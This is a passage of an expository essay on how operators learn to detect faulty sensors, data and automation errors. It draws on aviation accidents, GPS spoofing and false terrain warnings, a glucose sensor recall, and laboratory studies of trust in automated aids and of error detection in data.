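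Investigators can also agree on most of the events and still disagree about what caused them. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed only Boeing for the crash of flight 302. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), American and French investigators did not dispute Boeing's part in the crash but said the report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. The Ethiopian bureau blamed the sensor problem on electrical faults from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB (2023) thought that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor.

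French courts have disagreed about the Air France case. In April 2023, a court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash. In May 2026, an appeals court convicted both companies and held them solely culpable, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The BEA had also criticised the pilots' actions. Courts decide on guilt, while the BEA looks for ways to prevent the next accident, so the "cause" given in such a document depends partly on the document's purpose.

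Other investigations of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained the fundamental causes, because poor training and confusing procedures had made the error likely. The operators' action explains how the core overheated, but it is weak evidence about whether other operators in that control room would have done better.

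### Crews that met the same fault and landed

Accident files leave out most of the people who caught the error. Suppose 100 crews get the same false reading, and 95 catch it while five miss it and crash. Investigators will study only the five. They might find that all five crews were tired, but if the other 95 were just as tired, fatigue doesn't explain why only these five missed the fault.

Several of these accidents came after such missing cases, in which crews had the same kind of fault and did not crash. The Turkish aircraft had cut its engine power in the same way on two earlier flights, and the pilots had overridden it both times. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on two flights and crashed on the second. The European aviation regulator had analysed earlier incidents in which ice blocked airspeed probes, and the crews in those incidents had kept control of their aircraft. These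 cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that crews sometimes handled these faults.

A successful outcome can hide a mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. But like the operators at Three Mile Island, they had interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so no serious harm followed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions. When the valve at Three Mile Island stuck thirteen months after the memo, the operators there still had not received those instructions.

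The Lion Air crew that landed safely made an incomplete entry in the aircraft's defect log, according to the summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*. The entry did not mention that the stall warning had been active for most of the flight or that the crew had cut the power to the tail's motor. The mechanics did not find the faulty sensor, and the next crew took off in the morning with it still installed.

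## Reports and surveys from systems in use

The incomplete entry in the Lion Air defect log shows how much can depend on what one crew writes down for the next. Reports from daily operations have many such gaps, but they also cover cases in which people encountered a fault and came to no harm, which accident investigators rarely study. Interference with satellite navigation has produced thousands of these reports, along with automatic recordings from the aircraft.

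### How a false position reaches the terrain warning

GPS and similar systems calculate position, altitude and time from very weak radio signals, which jamming drowns out and spoofing replaces with false ones. In OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials concluded that states do nearly all the spoofing, as part of regional conflicts. They found no direct attacks on civilian aircraft.

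A spoofed position typically jumps by 60 to more than 200 nautical miles, faster than any airliner could fly. A receiver could reject such a jump, but jamming often comes first and makes the receiver lose the satellites. When it searches for them again, it has no recent position to compare with the false signal.

The receiver then passes the false data to other systems, including the terrain warning system. The basic part of that system uses radio altimeters to measure height above the ground, so spoofing does not affect it. The look-ahead part compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of terrain, obstacles and runways. It can take its horizontal position from the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements, but it relies on GPS for altitude.

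Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet and a false signal gives its altitude as 1,000 feet. If the map shows ground at 2,000 feet ahead, the look-ahead function of the terrain warning system will warn the crew to pull up. The map and the calculation are both correct, so the crew can find the error only by comparing the altitude with another source, such as the pressure altimeters.

Pilots can set the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along its route, to ignore GPS. This does not protect the terrain warning, because the warning's look-ahead function receives raw satellite data directly, according to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. OPSGROUP found that pilots commonly believe the setting protects the terrain warning too.

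### Why warnings continue after the signal recovers

False warnings often come at the destination, long after the aircraft has left the area of interference. OPSGROUP explains that the terrain system can keep the false position or altitude in memory even after the GPS receiver has fully recovered. The receiver may also appear to work normally while it still holds false data about the satellites' orbits, which could cause errors later in the flight.

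A normal GPS reading is poor evidence that the terrain warning is working properly, because the reading shows the receiver's current calculation, while the warning may rely on data the terrain system stored two hours earlier.

Some crews clear the memory by switching the terrain computer off and on at its circuit breaker. Operators who do this told OPSGROUP they saw no further false warnings later in the flight, though the group calls this evidence anecdotal. Manufacturers and regulators have been reluctant to allow such resets because a pilot might pull the wrong breaker or leave the seat. On some aircraft, including the Airbus A330, the breaker panel is outside the cockpit.

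IFALPA warns that the effects of interference can last into the aircraft's next flight. It asks pilots to record any suspected interference in the technical log so that mechanics can reset the equipment on the ground. If the pilots don't record it, the next crew may get a false warning even with no interference nearby.

### What a crew can compare

Pilots get no cockpit alert for GPS spoofing and have to recognize it from other signs. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, lists these signs, including a disagreement between the GPS position and the navigation computer's position, a clock that jumps, and an abnormal difference between airspeed and ground speed.

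Checking GPS ground speed against airspeed and wind is a form of analytical redundancy. An aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots and a 50-knot tailwind should have a ground speed of 500 knots. If GPS gives a ground speed of 300 knots, either the wind has changed to a 150-knot headwind or the GPS data are false.

Spoofing can cause some cross-checks to fail. Radio beacons on the ground give an independent position, but a navigation computer that accepts a false GPS position may reject genuine beacons because their listed locations seem too far away. OPSGROUP also points out that newer inertial systems blend GPS into their position. They still calculate a purely inertial position, which drifts slowly but cannot be altered by spoofing, so pilots have to know which position is displayed.

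Many pilots carry a tablet or handheld GPS receiver that they can compare with the aircraft's receiver. This check is weaker than it seems, because both devices use the same satellites and may accept the same false signal. OPSGROUP recommends keeping the portable device low in the cockpit, where it can receive signals from overhead but not from transmitters near the horizon. If the two receivers then disagree, the pilot has good reason to suspect spoofing, but agreement is weaker evidence that the signal is genuine. A wristwatch set before departure is a more independent check on the aircraft's clock.

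A crew that notices a conflict may still not know its cause. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, notes that pilots may at first be unsure whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects the whole area. Radio reports from other aircraft can help settle this.

### How common the interference is

The available figures measure different things. The airline trade association IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* gives the number of reports that Finland's transport agency received. OPSGROUP collected controllers' reports, tracking data and survey responses.

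| Source | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| IATA | 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025 (provisional), against 28.1 in 2021 | Aircraft of over 300 operators that share flight data |
| OPSGROUP | 5,655 spoofed flights in Cyprus's airspace between 15 July and 15 August 2024 | Positions that aircraft broadcast |
| OPSGROUP | 2,021 cases of interference at one control centre in seven months of 2024, including 595 of spoofing | Reports by controllers |
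| Hunt | 1,704 cases in Finland in 2025, and 421 in the first two months of 2026 | Reports to the transport agency |
| OPSGROUP | 69% of 1,997 respondents had very high or extreme concern about safety | A survey, mainly of airline and business pilots |

IATA's figures are the best evidence of a trend because they do not depend on anyone filing a report. The rate of signal loss doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then rose only slightly. But because IATA counts lost signals, it can miss spoofing, in which a receiver accepts a false signal. Many spoofed flights will still appear in the count because they were jammed first, but the figures do not distinguish them from flights that were only jammed. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

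Voluntary reports may become less complete as a problem becomes more common. OPSGROUP heard from crews who see spoofing so often that they have stopped reporting it. A fall in reports could therefore mean that interference has decreased or that crews are tired of reporting it, and distinguishing the two requires the recordings.

About 74% of respondents to the OPSGROUP survey had experienced spoofing, but OPSGROUP warns that this is not the share of all pilots who have. People who have had a frightening flight are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The same caution applies to the 69% of respondents who were very concerned.

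Hunt quotes an estimate of about 900 affected flights a day in 2026 from Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference. In the summer of 2024, OPSGROUP counted 41,000 spoofed flights in a month, or about 1,300 a day. The lower figure for 2026 may not reflect an improvement, because it covers interference in general and the 2024 figure covers spoofing.

### How crews come to expect false alarms

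At the control centre in the table, controllers recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs that they attributed to spoofing. That is one warning for every 17 reported cases of spoofing. The true rate could be higher, because controllers may not hear about warnings that crews ignored.

OPSGROUP reports that repeated false alarms have made crews suspicious of terrain warnings and slower to respond to them. Some warnings have continued from cruising altitude to landing. Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told Hunt that colleagues regularly get false warnings and that "it's becoming normalized". Hay, who flies mainly over the Pacific, had not experienced spoofing himself.

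In Meyer's terms, this is a loss of compliance, and laboratory experiments on false alarms would predict it. Spoofing affects the look-ahead warnings but not the basic ones, and both kinds can instruct a pilot to pull up. The danger is that a pilot who learns to doubt every such warning will also doubt the ones that still work, which Lee and See would describe as trust with low functional specificity. OPSGROUP therefore advises crews to review the difference before the approach and to obey every basic warning immediately.

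RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces a list of possible effects on pilots from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide. The list includes mistrust of cockpit systems and "delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts". Experts expect these effects, and some crews describe them, but nobody has published a count of genuine terrain warnings that pilots disregarded because of earlier false ones.

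### Climbing at once or checking first

The standard response to a terrain warning is still an immediate climb, but false alerts have made this awkward. The FAA's *GPS Interference*, a set of slides for pilots, tells them to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures, then says they must either ignore a false alert or carry out the mandatory escape manoeuvre.

Needless climbs are dangerous too. Controllers told OPSGROUP of aircraft that climbed without warning and came too close to others. During an escape from terrain, the terrain warning takes priority over the collision avoidance system, so the crew loses some of its protection against collision while climbing through other traffic. At high altitude an aircraft has little spare speed, and some crews reported that a climb brought them close to a stall.

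Whether a terrain warning is likely to be genuine depends heavily on where the aircraft is. If the pressure altimeters read 35,000 feet, the warning cannot be right, because the highest mountain on Earth reaches about 29,000 feet, and climbing in response can only do harm. At 4,000 feet in cloud among hills, the same warning may be true.

If only one warning in 1,000 is genuine in that second situation, and the crew has no other evidence, climbing is still the better choice as long as hitting the ground is more than 999 times as bad as a needless climb, which it probably is. Even if one needless climb in 10,000 ended in a fatal accident, ignoring the warnings would be about ten times as deadly as obeying them. An independent measurement of height or a clear view of the terrain would be a much better reason to ignore them than a long run of false alarms.

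OPSGROUP proposed a compromise in which crews would take perhaps five seconds to consider the weather and altitude before responding. In that time, an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 60 feet. At 180 knots it also travels about 1,500 feet forward, which removes another 150 feet of clearance if the ground rises one foot in ten. So the pause would usually reduce clearance by about 200 feet. That would matter little at cruising altitude but could be decisive in a real emergency near the ground. Five seconds is also too short to ask a controller for help.

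The group also asked for a procedure for repeated warnings, because a crew that breaks off an approach and flies it again will probably get the same false warning. This happened to the pilots in Smith and colleagues' simulator study.

European advice has not adopted the pause. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), which replaced the earlier bulletin in July, tells airlines to train their crews and to follow the aircraft manufacturer's instructions on spoofing. It sets no general rule for when a crew may disregard a pull-up warning, and its recommendations are not mandatory. It adds a radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", that pilots can use to tell a controller they are climbing because of such a warning. The controller can then alert nearby aircraft, which makes a needless climb less dangerous without requiring the crew to decide first whether the warning is false.

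Crews can also prepare before they reach the area. EASA supports tablet maps that show recent interference along the route. OPSGROUP suggests switching off the look-ahead warnings at cruising altitude, if the airline's procedures allow it, and setting a reminder to switch them on again. A pilot who forgets will start the descent without the protection.

Controllers can provide a separate check on terrain. IATA recommends ground equipment that compares an aircraft's pressure altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. Pressure altitude does not come from satellites, but the position an aircraft broadcasts comes from its GPS receiver, so the check is fully independent of GPS only if the equipment gets the aircraft's position from radar.

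### Signallers who understood their automation

Spoofing interferes with a system that pilots had good reason to trust. Balfe and colleagues (2018) studied railway signallers, who have a more settled relationship with the software that sets routes for trains. The software uses the timetable and the trains' positions, and signallers step in when they want something different.

The researchers watched experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes each, sorted their actions into five kinds of activity, and compared these with their answers to a questionnaire about trust. Even at very similar workstations, some signallers intervened often while others left the software to work. These groups also differed in some aspects of their trust.

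Laboratory studies usually find that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but among the signallers the strongest factor was how well they understood it. One plausible reason is that people in a laboratory have used the aid for only an hour and can judge little except how often it is right. A signaller who has used the same software for years already knows roughly how often it makes a poor choice, and gains more from knowing when it will make one. For example, a signaller who knows that the software follows the timetable can expect poor choices when the timetable is out of date.

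The study is useful evidence because the signallers were doing their real jobs. But the questionnaire recorded how well they felt they understood the software, which may differ from how well they actually understood it. The pilots who thought they had protected their terrain warning by removing GPS from the navigation computer might also have said they understood their equipment. The study also cannot show whether understanding the software led signallers to use it differently or whether using it taught them how it worked. And because it observed ordinary shifts, it did not test whether understanding helps a signaller catch false data.

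### A glucose sensor that reads too low

A person with diabetes who wears a glucose sensor is also an operator, usually with little training and nobody to consult. The sensor sits under the skin and every few minutes sends a phone a reading, which the wearer uses to decide whether to eat or how much insulin to take.

In November 2025 Abbott announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which could show falsely low glucose for long periods. The company traced the problem to one production line and said it affected about three million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already been used or had expired. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. Of these, 57 of the adverse events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

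A falsely low glucose reading is dangerous because the sensible response makes the real problem worse. Someone whose glucose is already high may eat sugar or put off an insulin dose, which raises it further. If the sensor still reads low, the person may do the same again.

Abbott told users to check their sensor's serial number on a website, stop using any affected sensor and ask for a free replacement. It also advised them to use a blood glucose meter for treatment decisions when the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. The meter tests a drop of blood from the finger, so the sensor's fault does not affect it.

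It can be difficult to know when to test. Thirst and frequent urination suggest high glucose, and shaking and sweating suggest low glucose, but symptoms vary and some people hardly notice them. The wearer also has reason to test if readings stay low after a meal, or are low night after night when they never used to be. Testing at set times as well would catch a fault that produces believable numbers.

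A home user with a low reading from a glucose monitor usually has longer to check it than a pilot with a terrain warning, and a finger test takes about a minute. But if glucose really is low, it can become dangerous quickly, so someone who has symptoms and cannot test straight away is safer taking sugar first. A crew in cloud near high ground should climb when they get a terrain warning for much the same reason.

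These figures can't be used to calculate the risk per sensor, because the 736 reports came from around the world, while the three million sensors were all in the United States. People with diabetes also have emergencies for other reasons, so some of the events may have had nothing to do with the sensor, and other users may have been harmed without suspecting the sensor.

### What drivers believe their sensors can detect

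Millions of drivers also depend on sensors in driver assistance systems. *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018) reports a survey by McDonald, Carney and McGehee for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which asked owners of recent cars about the systems in their own vehicles.

Only 21% of owners of cars with blind-spot monitoring knew that it could not detect vehicles passing at very high speed. Of owners of cars with automatic emergency braking, 33% did not realise that the system relied on cameras or sensors that dirt, ice or snow could block. Drivers who do not know this have no reason to clean the sensors or to expect the system to work less well in snow.

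Such a survey is a good way to find out what drivers believe, and it can show a manufacturer or an instructor which limits to explain, but it is weaker evidence of what drivers do. A driver who misunderstands blind-spot monitoring may still look over one shoulder from habit, while another who knows its limits may have stopped looking. The cars in the survey are also now about ten years old, and both the systems and drivers' familiarity with them have changed.

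### Errors that nobody noticed

A more basic limit of questionnaires and voluntary reports is that people can report only the errors they know about. OPSGROUP's controllers regularly saw aircraft leave airports in spoofed areas on the wrong track, sometimes towards restricted airspace, and often without the crew realising. These errors were recorded because controllers saw them on radar. Outside radar coverage, the crews might have had nothing to report.

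Automatic recordings help, but they do not show whether crews noticed the fault. If recorders show 1,000 spoofed flights in a month and pilots report 200, the other 800 crews may have missed the spoofing, or they may have noticed it and dealt with it without filing a report. Better displays or training would address the first problem, and an easier reporting form would address the second.

To find out which faults crews noticed, an airline would have to match each recorded fault with what the crew did in the next few minutes. A crew that switched to radio beacons or asked a controller for its position had probably noticed something. If the crew changed nothing, it may have missed the fault or judged it unimportant, so someone would still need to ask the crew soon after landing.

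## How people learn how often data and aids are wrong

Crews who never discover that they missed a fault have no reason to change their opinion of the equipment. In a laboratory, researchers can make sure people see the faults and then track how their trust changes.

### Trust after a pump fault

Lee and Moray measured trust in 1992 with a simulated pasteurization plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants ran two pumps and a heater for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. They could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40.

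Trust rose while the plant ran well, fell when a pump malfunctioned, and then recovered. In a doctoral thesis on the same plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials.

In later experiments, published in 1994, Lee and Moray also asked people how confident they were in their own manual control. People tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher. An operator who rates a controller six out of ten may therefore use it if they rate their own skill at four, but take over if they rate it at eight.

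Lee's equation for people's use of the controllers accounted for most of the variation in that use. It combined ratings of trust and self-confidence with a term for each person's general tendency towards manual or automatic control, so the two ratings account for only part of the equation's fit. Lee and See add that some people's trust changes a great deal when the automation's capability changes, while other people's hardly changes.

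Trust also affects what people can learn next, because they watch automation less when they trust it. Lee found this, as did Muir and Moray in 1996. Operators who distrust a controller but leave it running get plenty of evidence about it. If they take over by hand, they no longer see whether it would have worked, so unjustified distrust could last as long as unjustified trust.

### Estimating an aid's reliability one answer at a time

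Estimates of an aid's reliability can be checked for accuracy, unlike ratings of trust. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed data from 240 students who, across three experiments, estimated an aid's reliability after every answer it gave.

Each student used a set of rules to sort ships on a display into six types. The student chose a type, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct type, and the student used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next answer would be right.

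The aid's reliability changed without notice. In the first experiment, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another over the first 40 ships. After that, it was right 75% of the time for both. In the second, its reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups and stayed at 75% for the third. In the third, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. On average, the students' estimates of the aid's reliability followed these changes but lagged and never fully caught up. The most recent answer had a large effect on the estimates.

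Strickland and colleagues compared several accounts of how people might produce such estimates. One assumes that the aid has a single fixed reliability, so a person counts all its past successes and errors equally. Another, the *delta rule*, assumes that a person moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Three other accounts assume that people draw on particular memories, such as one recent experience, rather than keeping a running estimate. A further account assumes that people leave their estimate alone until the evidence against it is strong, and then make a big change. The researchers also included a baseline in which people learn nothing.

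The best overall account was a version of the delta rule with two learning rates. In this model, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than some threshold, the person reports the fast one, as if the aid had changed.

In the first experiment's high-reliability group, the slow rate averaged 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 31 percentage points. The table shows these values applied to someone whose two estimates both start at 90%.

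| What the aid does | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Makes another error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Gives a correct answer | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

One error barely affects this person's confidence, a second alarms them, and a single success then restores most of their confidence. Real people's answers followed this pattern less closely, and the model allows for random variation in them.

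This account fitted best in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, one student's unusual answers made a memory account fit best. Individual students differed, though, and among the 83% whose answers clearly favoured one account, the two forms of the delta rule together described between 26% and 61%, depending on the group. In the group whose aid's reliability dropped only to 70%, the no-learning baseline fitted best for 47%. Some of these students may not have tried to track the aid's reliability.

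Giving extra weight to recent errors makes sense if a frozen sensor feeds the aid, because the next answer is then more likely to be wrong after an error. Suppose an aid has been right 1,000 times in a row when its sensor fails and every answer becomes wrong. Someone who counts all results equally will need 1,000 errors to lower their estimate of the aid's accuracy to 50%. With the delta rule, the slow estimate reaches 50% after 23 errors and the fast one after two.

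But if errors are isolated accidents, the same habit makes people doubt good advice. The ship experiments had both patterns. Reliability changed between long phases, but the number of errors within each small block of ships was fixed, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right. The students still lowered their estimates after an error.

These students also had far better conditions for learning than most operators. They saw the correct answer within moments every time and had no other task. Strickland and colleagues suggest that people with a heavy workload might stop updating their estimates for a while, and that experts who have seen thousands of cases might change theirs only after a notable event. Each student saw at most 160 ships, too few to test the suggestion about experts.

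### When nobody reveals the right answer

Operators usually learn whether advice was right only if they check it or something goes wrong. Suppose 2% of an aid's advice is wrong and an operator checks 50 out of 1,000 pieces at random. There will be about 20 errors, and the operator will find one on average. An operator who finds one error and assumes the other 950 pieces were correct will estimate the error rate at 0.1%, one-twentieth of the true rate.

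The operator could count only the 50 checks, which would give the right rate on average. But 36% of operators who did this would find no errors. Even 300 checks without an error would not rule out an error rate of 1%, because at that rate about one operator in 20 would still find nothing. An operator could not realistically learn from personal experience how often a sensor freezes if it does so once in 10,000 hours.

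People who never see the correct answer can still compare the aid's answers with their own. In a 2024 study by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, participants saw a picture made of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An aid also gave an answer, and nobody told the participants the correct one. They knew that the aid's accuracy could vary from one block of pictures to the next.

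In the first experiment, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% across 300 pictures for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Trust declined in both groups. But in the second experiment, people whose aid improved from 70% to 100% came to trust it more. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used an unreliable aid.

Part of the difficulty may be that an improvement is hard to see. If a person working alone is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the person will agree with an aid of reliability *r* in a proportion of cases equal to

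0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*.

When the aid's accuracy improves from 50% to 100%, agreement rises only from 50% to 70%. This small rise cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement would rise even less for an aid that improved from 70%, yet trust in that aid did increase.

### Looking for errors planted in pension records

Many people work with data directly and have no aid to compare with their own judgement. Barbara Klein, an information systems researcher (not the Klein of the problem-detection study), studied for years how such people find wrong entries. Like an operator with a faulty sensor, someone reading a personnel file may see a wrong value that looks normal. *Incentives, Base Rate Expectations, and False Alarms* (Klein, 2001) cites estimates that 1% to 10% of the items in organisations' databases are inaccurate.

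Laboratory experiments reported in *Can humans detect errors in data?* (Klein, Goodhue and Davis, 1997) found that explicit goals and incentives could change how well people detected errors in data. This challenged earlier research, which had suggested that people are poor at detecting them. In one experiment, participants calculated pension benefits from records that contained planted errors. One group first read in a memo that the clients who supplied the data tended to make a lot of errors. A second group read that the data were mostly free of errors, and a third group's memo did not mention errors.

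The researchers also varied the incentive. In three of the four versions, the best 30% of participants had a chance to win $100. One version gave error detection three times as much weight as the pension calculations, another did the reverse, and the third rewarded detection but penalised false alarms. In the fourth, all participants had a chance to win the prize regardless of performance.

The incentives affected the hit rate but not the false alarm rate. False alarms fell from 5% to 3% of correct values with the penalty, but the difference was not significant. Klein's summary of the results reports no effect of the memo.

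*Detecting errors in data* (Klein, 2001) reports in full a second experiment, in which participants formed their expectations about the error rate by working with data. Before the main task, one group did the calculations for another division whose data had a 30% error rate, and a second group worked with data that had a 4% error rate. A third group went straight to the main task. This time, both expectations and incentives affected hits and false alarms.

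People who had seen few errors and could win a prize for finding them raised more than seven false alarms on average, while each of the other eight groups averaged fewer than one. The prize scheme did not penalize false alarms, so under signal detection theory it was reasonable to report errors on weaker evidence. But people who expect few errors should be more reluctant to report one, and people offered the same prize without having seen earlier data raised few false alarms. The result is hard to explain, but it suggests that rewarding plant staff for reporting faulty sensors could lead to more false alarms.

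### Why experience may do more than a memo

The two experiments suggest that people use an error rate they have experienced more readily than one they have read about, but do not show why. The memo gave no number, so people who read that a client made "a lot" of errors might have imagined 5% or 50%. Neither experiment randomly assigned some participants to read a memo and others to experience the errors. Participants who had already processed one set of records had also practised the calculation and seen what some wrong entries looked like.

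An older experiment supports the idea that examples matter more than the rate itself. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1982), in *Experience and the base-rate fallacy*, found that people who had experienced how a base rate was related to the diagnostic evidence could use it in their judgements, while people who had experienced only the base rate did not use it.

In the water tank example, an operator who knew only the base rate would know that 1% of level readings are bad. To experience the relation, the operator would have to see many pairs of readings from the level and pressure gauges and learn each time whether the level gauge was faulty. That experience would give the operator a sense of how often a 20-millimetre difference is harmless. Written information could in principle supply the same numbers, but the operator would have to combine them using Bayes' rule, which few people do in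 their heads.

### Interviews with people who use the data

Students offered a $100 prize may behave differently from people whose jobs depend on the data, so Klein interviewed professionals. *User Detection of Errors in Data* (Klein, 1998) summarises interviews with 25 people who worked in actuarial work, inventory management, consumer product management and municipal bond analysis, which involves judging the finances of towns and cities that borrow money. Their expectations about data errors came from several years of working with data and were related to how much error detection they reported (p < 0.05).

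This agrees with the laboratory result, but an interview cannot show whether analysts expected errors before they began catching them. An analyst who catches many errors will come to believe that errors are common. The experiment with planted errors is better evidence that expectations affect detection, because Klein controlled what people had seen. Like voluntary reports, the interviews also leave out errors that nobody noticed.

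The interviews are more useful for showing what makes people look for errors. The 20 interviews in Klein (2000), *Detecting Data Errors in Organizational Settings*, pointed to strong informal incentives, whether an error would matter, and the expected error rate. The ten actuaries interviewed for Klein (1997), *How Do Actuaries Use Data Containing Errors?*, considered cost and feasibility before they corrected an error. Klein (2007), *Detection and correction of data errors*, concluded that consulting actuaries detect errors effectively, and that the ease of correcting an error affects whether they look for it.

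The last finding probably applies to operators too. If a request to repair a gauge goes unanswered for months, an operator gains little by finding another bad one. A manager might then blame poor attention or training for a problem that faster repairs would solve.

### An overall rate and the conditions for error

In the ship experiments, the aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so students could learn at most how often it was wrong. Real sensors often fail for a reason, and people can learn the conditions in which they fail.

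Suppose a decision aid on an aircraft gives 1,000 pieces of advice, and 95% of them are right. One of its sensors sometimes ices up in cloud, and the aircraft is in cloud for 200 of those 1,000.

| | Pieces of advice | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cloud | 200 | 46 | 23% |
| Out of cloud | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A pilot who knows only the 95% figure has the same reason to doubt every piece of advice. If this pilot has time to check 200 pieces and picks them at random, he or she will check about ten of the 50 errors. A pilot who knows about the ice can make all 200 checks in cloud and cover 46. Both pilots are perfectly calibrated on average, but only the second has what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

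The overall error rate still helps an airline decide whether to buy the aid. A pilot also needs a rough error rate for cloud to judge whether a check is worthwhile, using the base-rate calculation for warning flags. Knowing about ice could also make a pilot careless in clear air, where four errors remain.

People can also confuse how often errors occur under a condition with how often advice given under that condition is wrong. In the table, 92% of the errors happen in cloud, but only 23% of the advice given in cloud is wrong. A pilot who confuses the two figures will reject a lot of good advice. Auditors estimate both kinds of probability when they plan their work. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) had auditors learn error frequencies through experience. The auditors then estimated either how likely a certain type of error was in one part of a company's accounts, or how likely an error of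 that type was to have come from that part. They also divided their working hours among the areas to check. An auditor who misjudges these probabilities will check some areas too much and others too little.

Some conditions in which an aid fails are easier to learn than others. Strickland and colleagues describe work by Bansal and colleagues (2019) on an aid's "error boundaries", the combinations of circumstances in which it goes wrong. How well people and aids performed together depended on how simple the boundary was and on whether the aid failed every time or only sometimes. Ice in cloud is a simple condition, but the aid is still right in most clouds, so a pilot could easily have several good flights through cloud and decide there was no problem.

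Even so, an operator can learn more from a few errors about the conditions in which an aid fails than about its overall error rate. Suppose a pilot has found three errors in 1,000 pieces of advice, all in cloud. The true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 to 8.8 errors per 1,000. But if the aircraft is in cloud a fifth of the time and cloud has no effect, the chance of all three errors occurring in cloud is one in 125.

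However, the pilot must have thought of cloud beforehand. Someone who looks back over 20 unrelated conditions, each present a fifth of the time, has about a 15% chance of finding at least one that was present for all three errors by chance. A pilot who knows that water can freeze in a probe has much more reason to suspect cloud than, say, the day of the week. Late feedback makes the search harder, since a pilot who hears in May that a reading in March was wrong may not remember the weather.

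Most operators will not see even three errors of the same type, so they have to learn from errors that other people have found. Klein calls this indirect experience and proposed comparing it with direct experience. One group would work through pension records containing 20 errors, another would read about five errors that someone else had found, and a third would do neither. She planned to exclude anyone in the first group who found fewer than five errors, because they would have had little experience of detecting them. This exclusion would also remove the weakest detectors from only one group, making direct experience look more effective than it is.

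## What training improves error detection

Psychologists in Berlin ran a comparison like the one Klein proposed, using an automated aid instead of pension records. Some trainees only heard that the aid could fail, while others also saw it fail during practice.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on a version of the simulated life-support system described earlier. Everyone was told that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly before accepting them.

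Even after practice, five participants (21%) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the test. According to Manzey and colleagues, these participants had generally checked too little. Five errors are too few to show how many the practice prevented. The later experiment with 88 students provides better evidence. Students who had already seen the aid fail followed its final wrong diagnosis less often. Reichenbach and colleagues had warned all 88 to cross-check every diagnosis, so seeing a failure had an effect beyond that of the warning.

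*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested whether the benefit of training on one kind of failure carries over to another. The analysis covered 23 engineering students, all of whom had been told that the aid could fail. Ten faults occurred during an hour of practice. The aid reported all ten to one group but only eight to the other. The experimenter gave feedback every 20 minutes, so the second group learned about the two faults the aid had missed.

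In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. It later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Only heard about failures | Also met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
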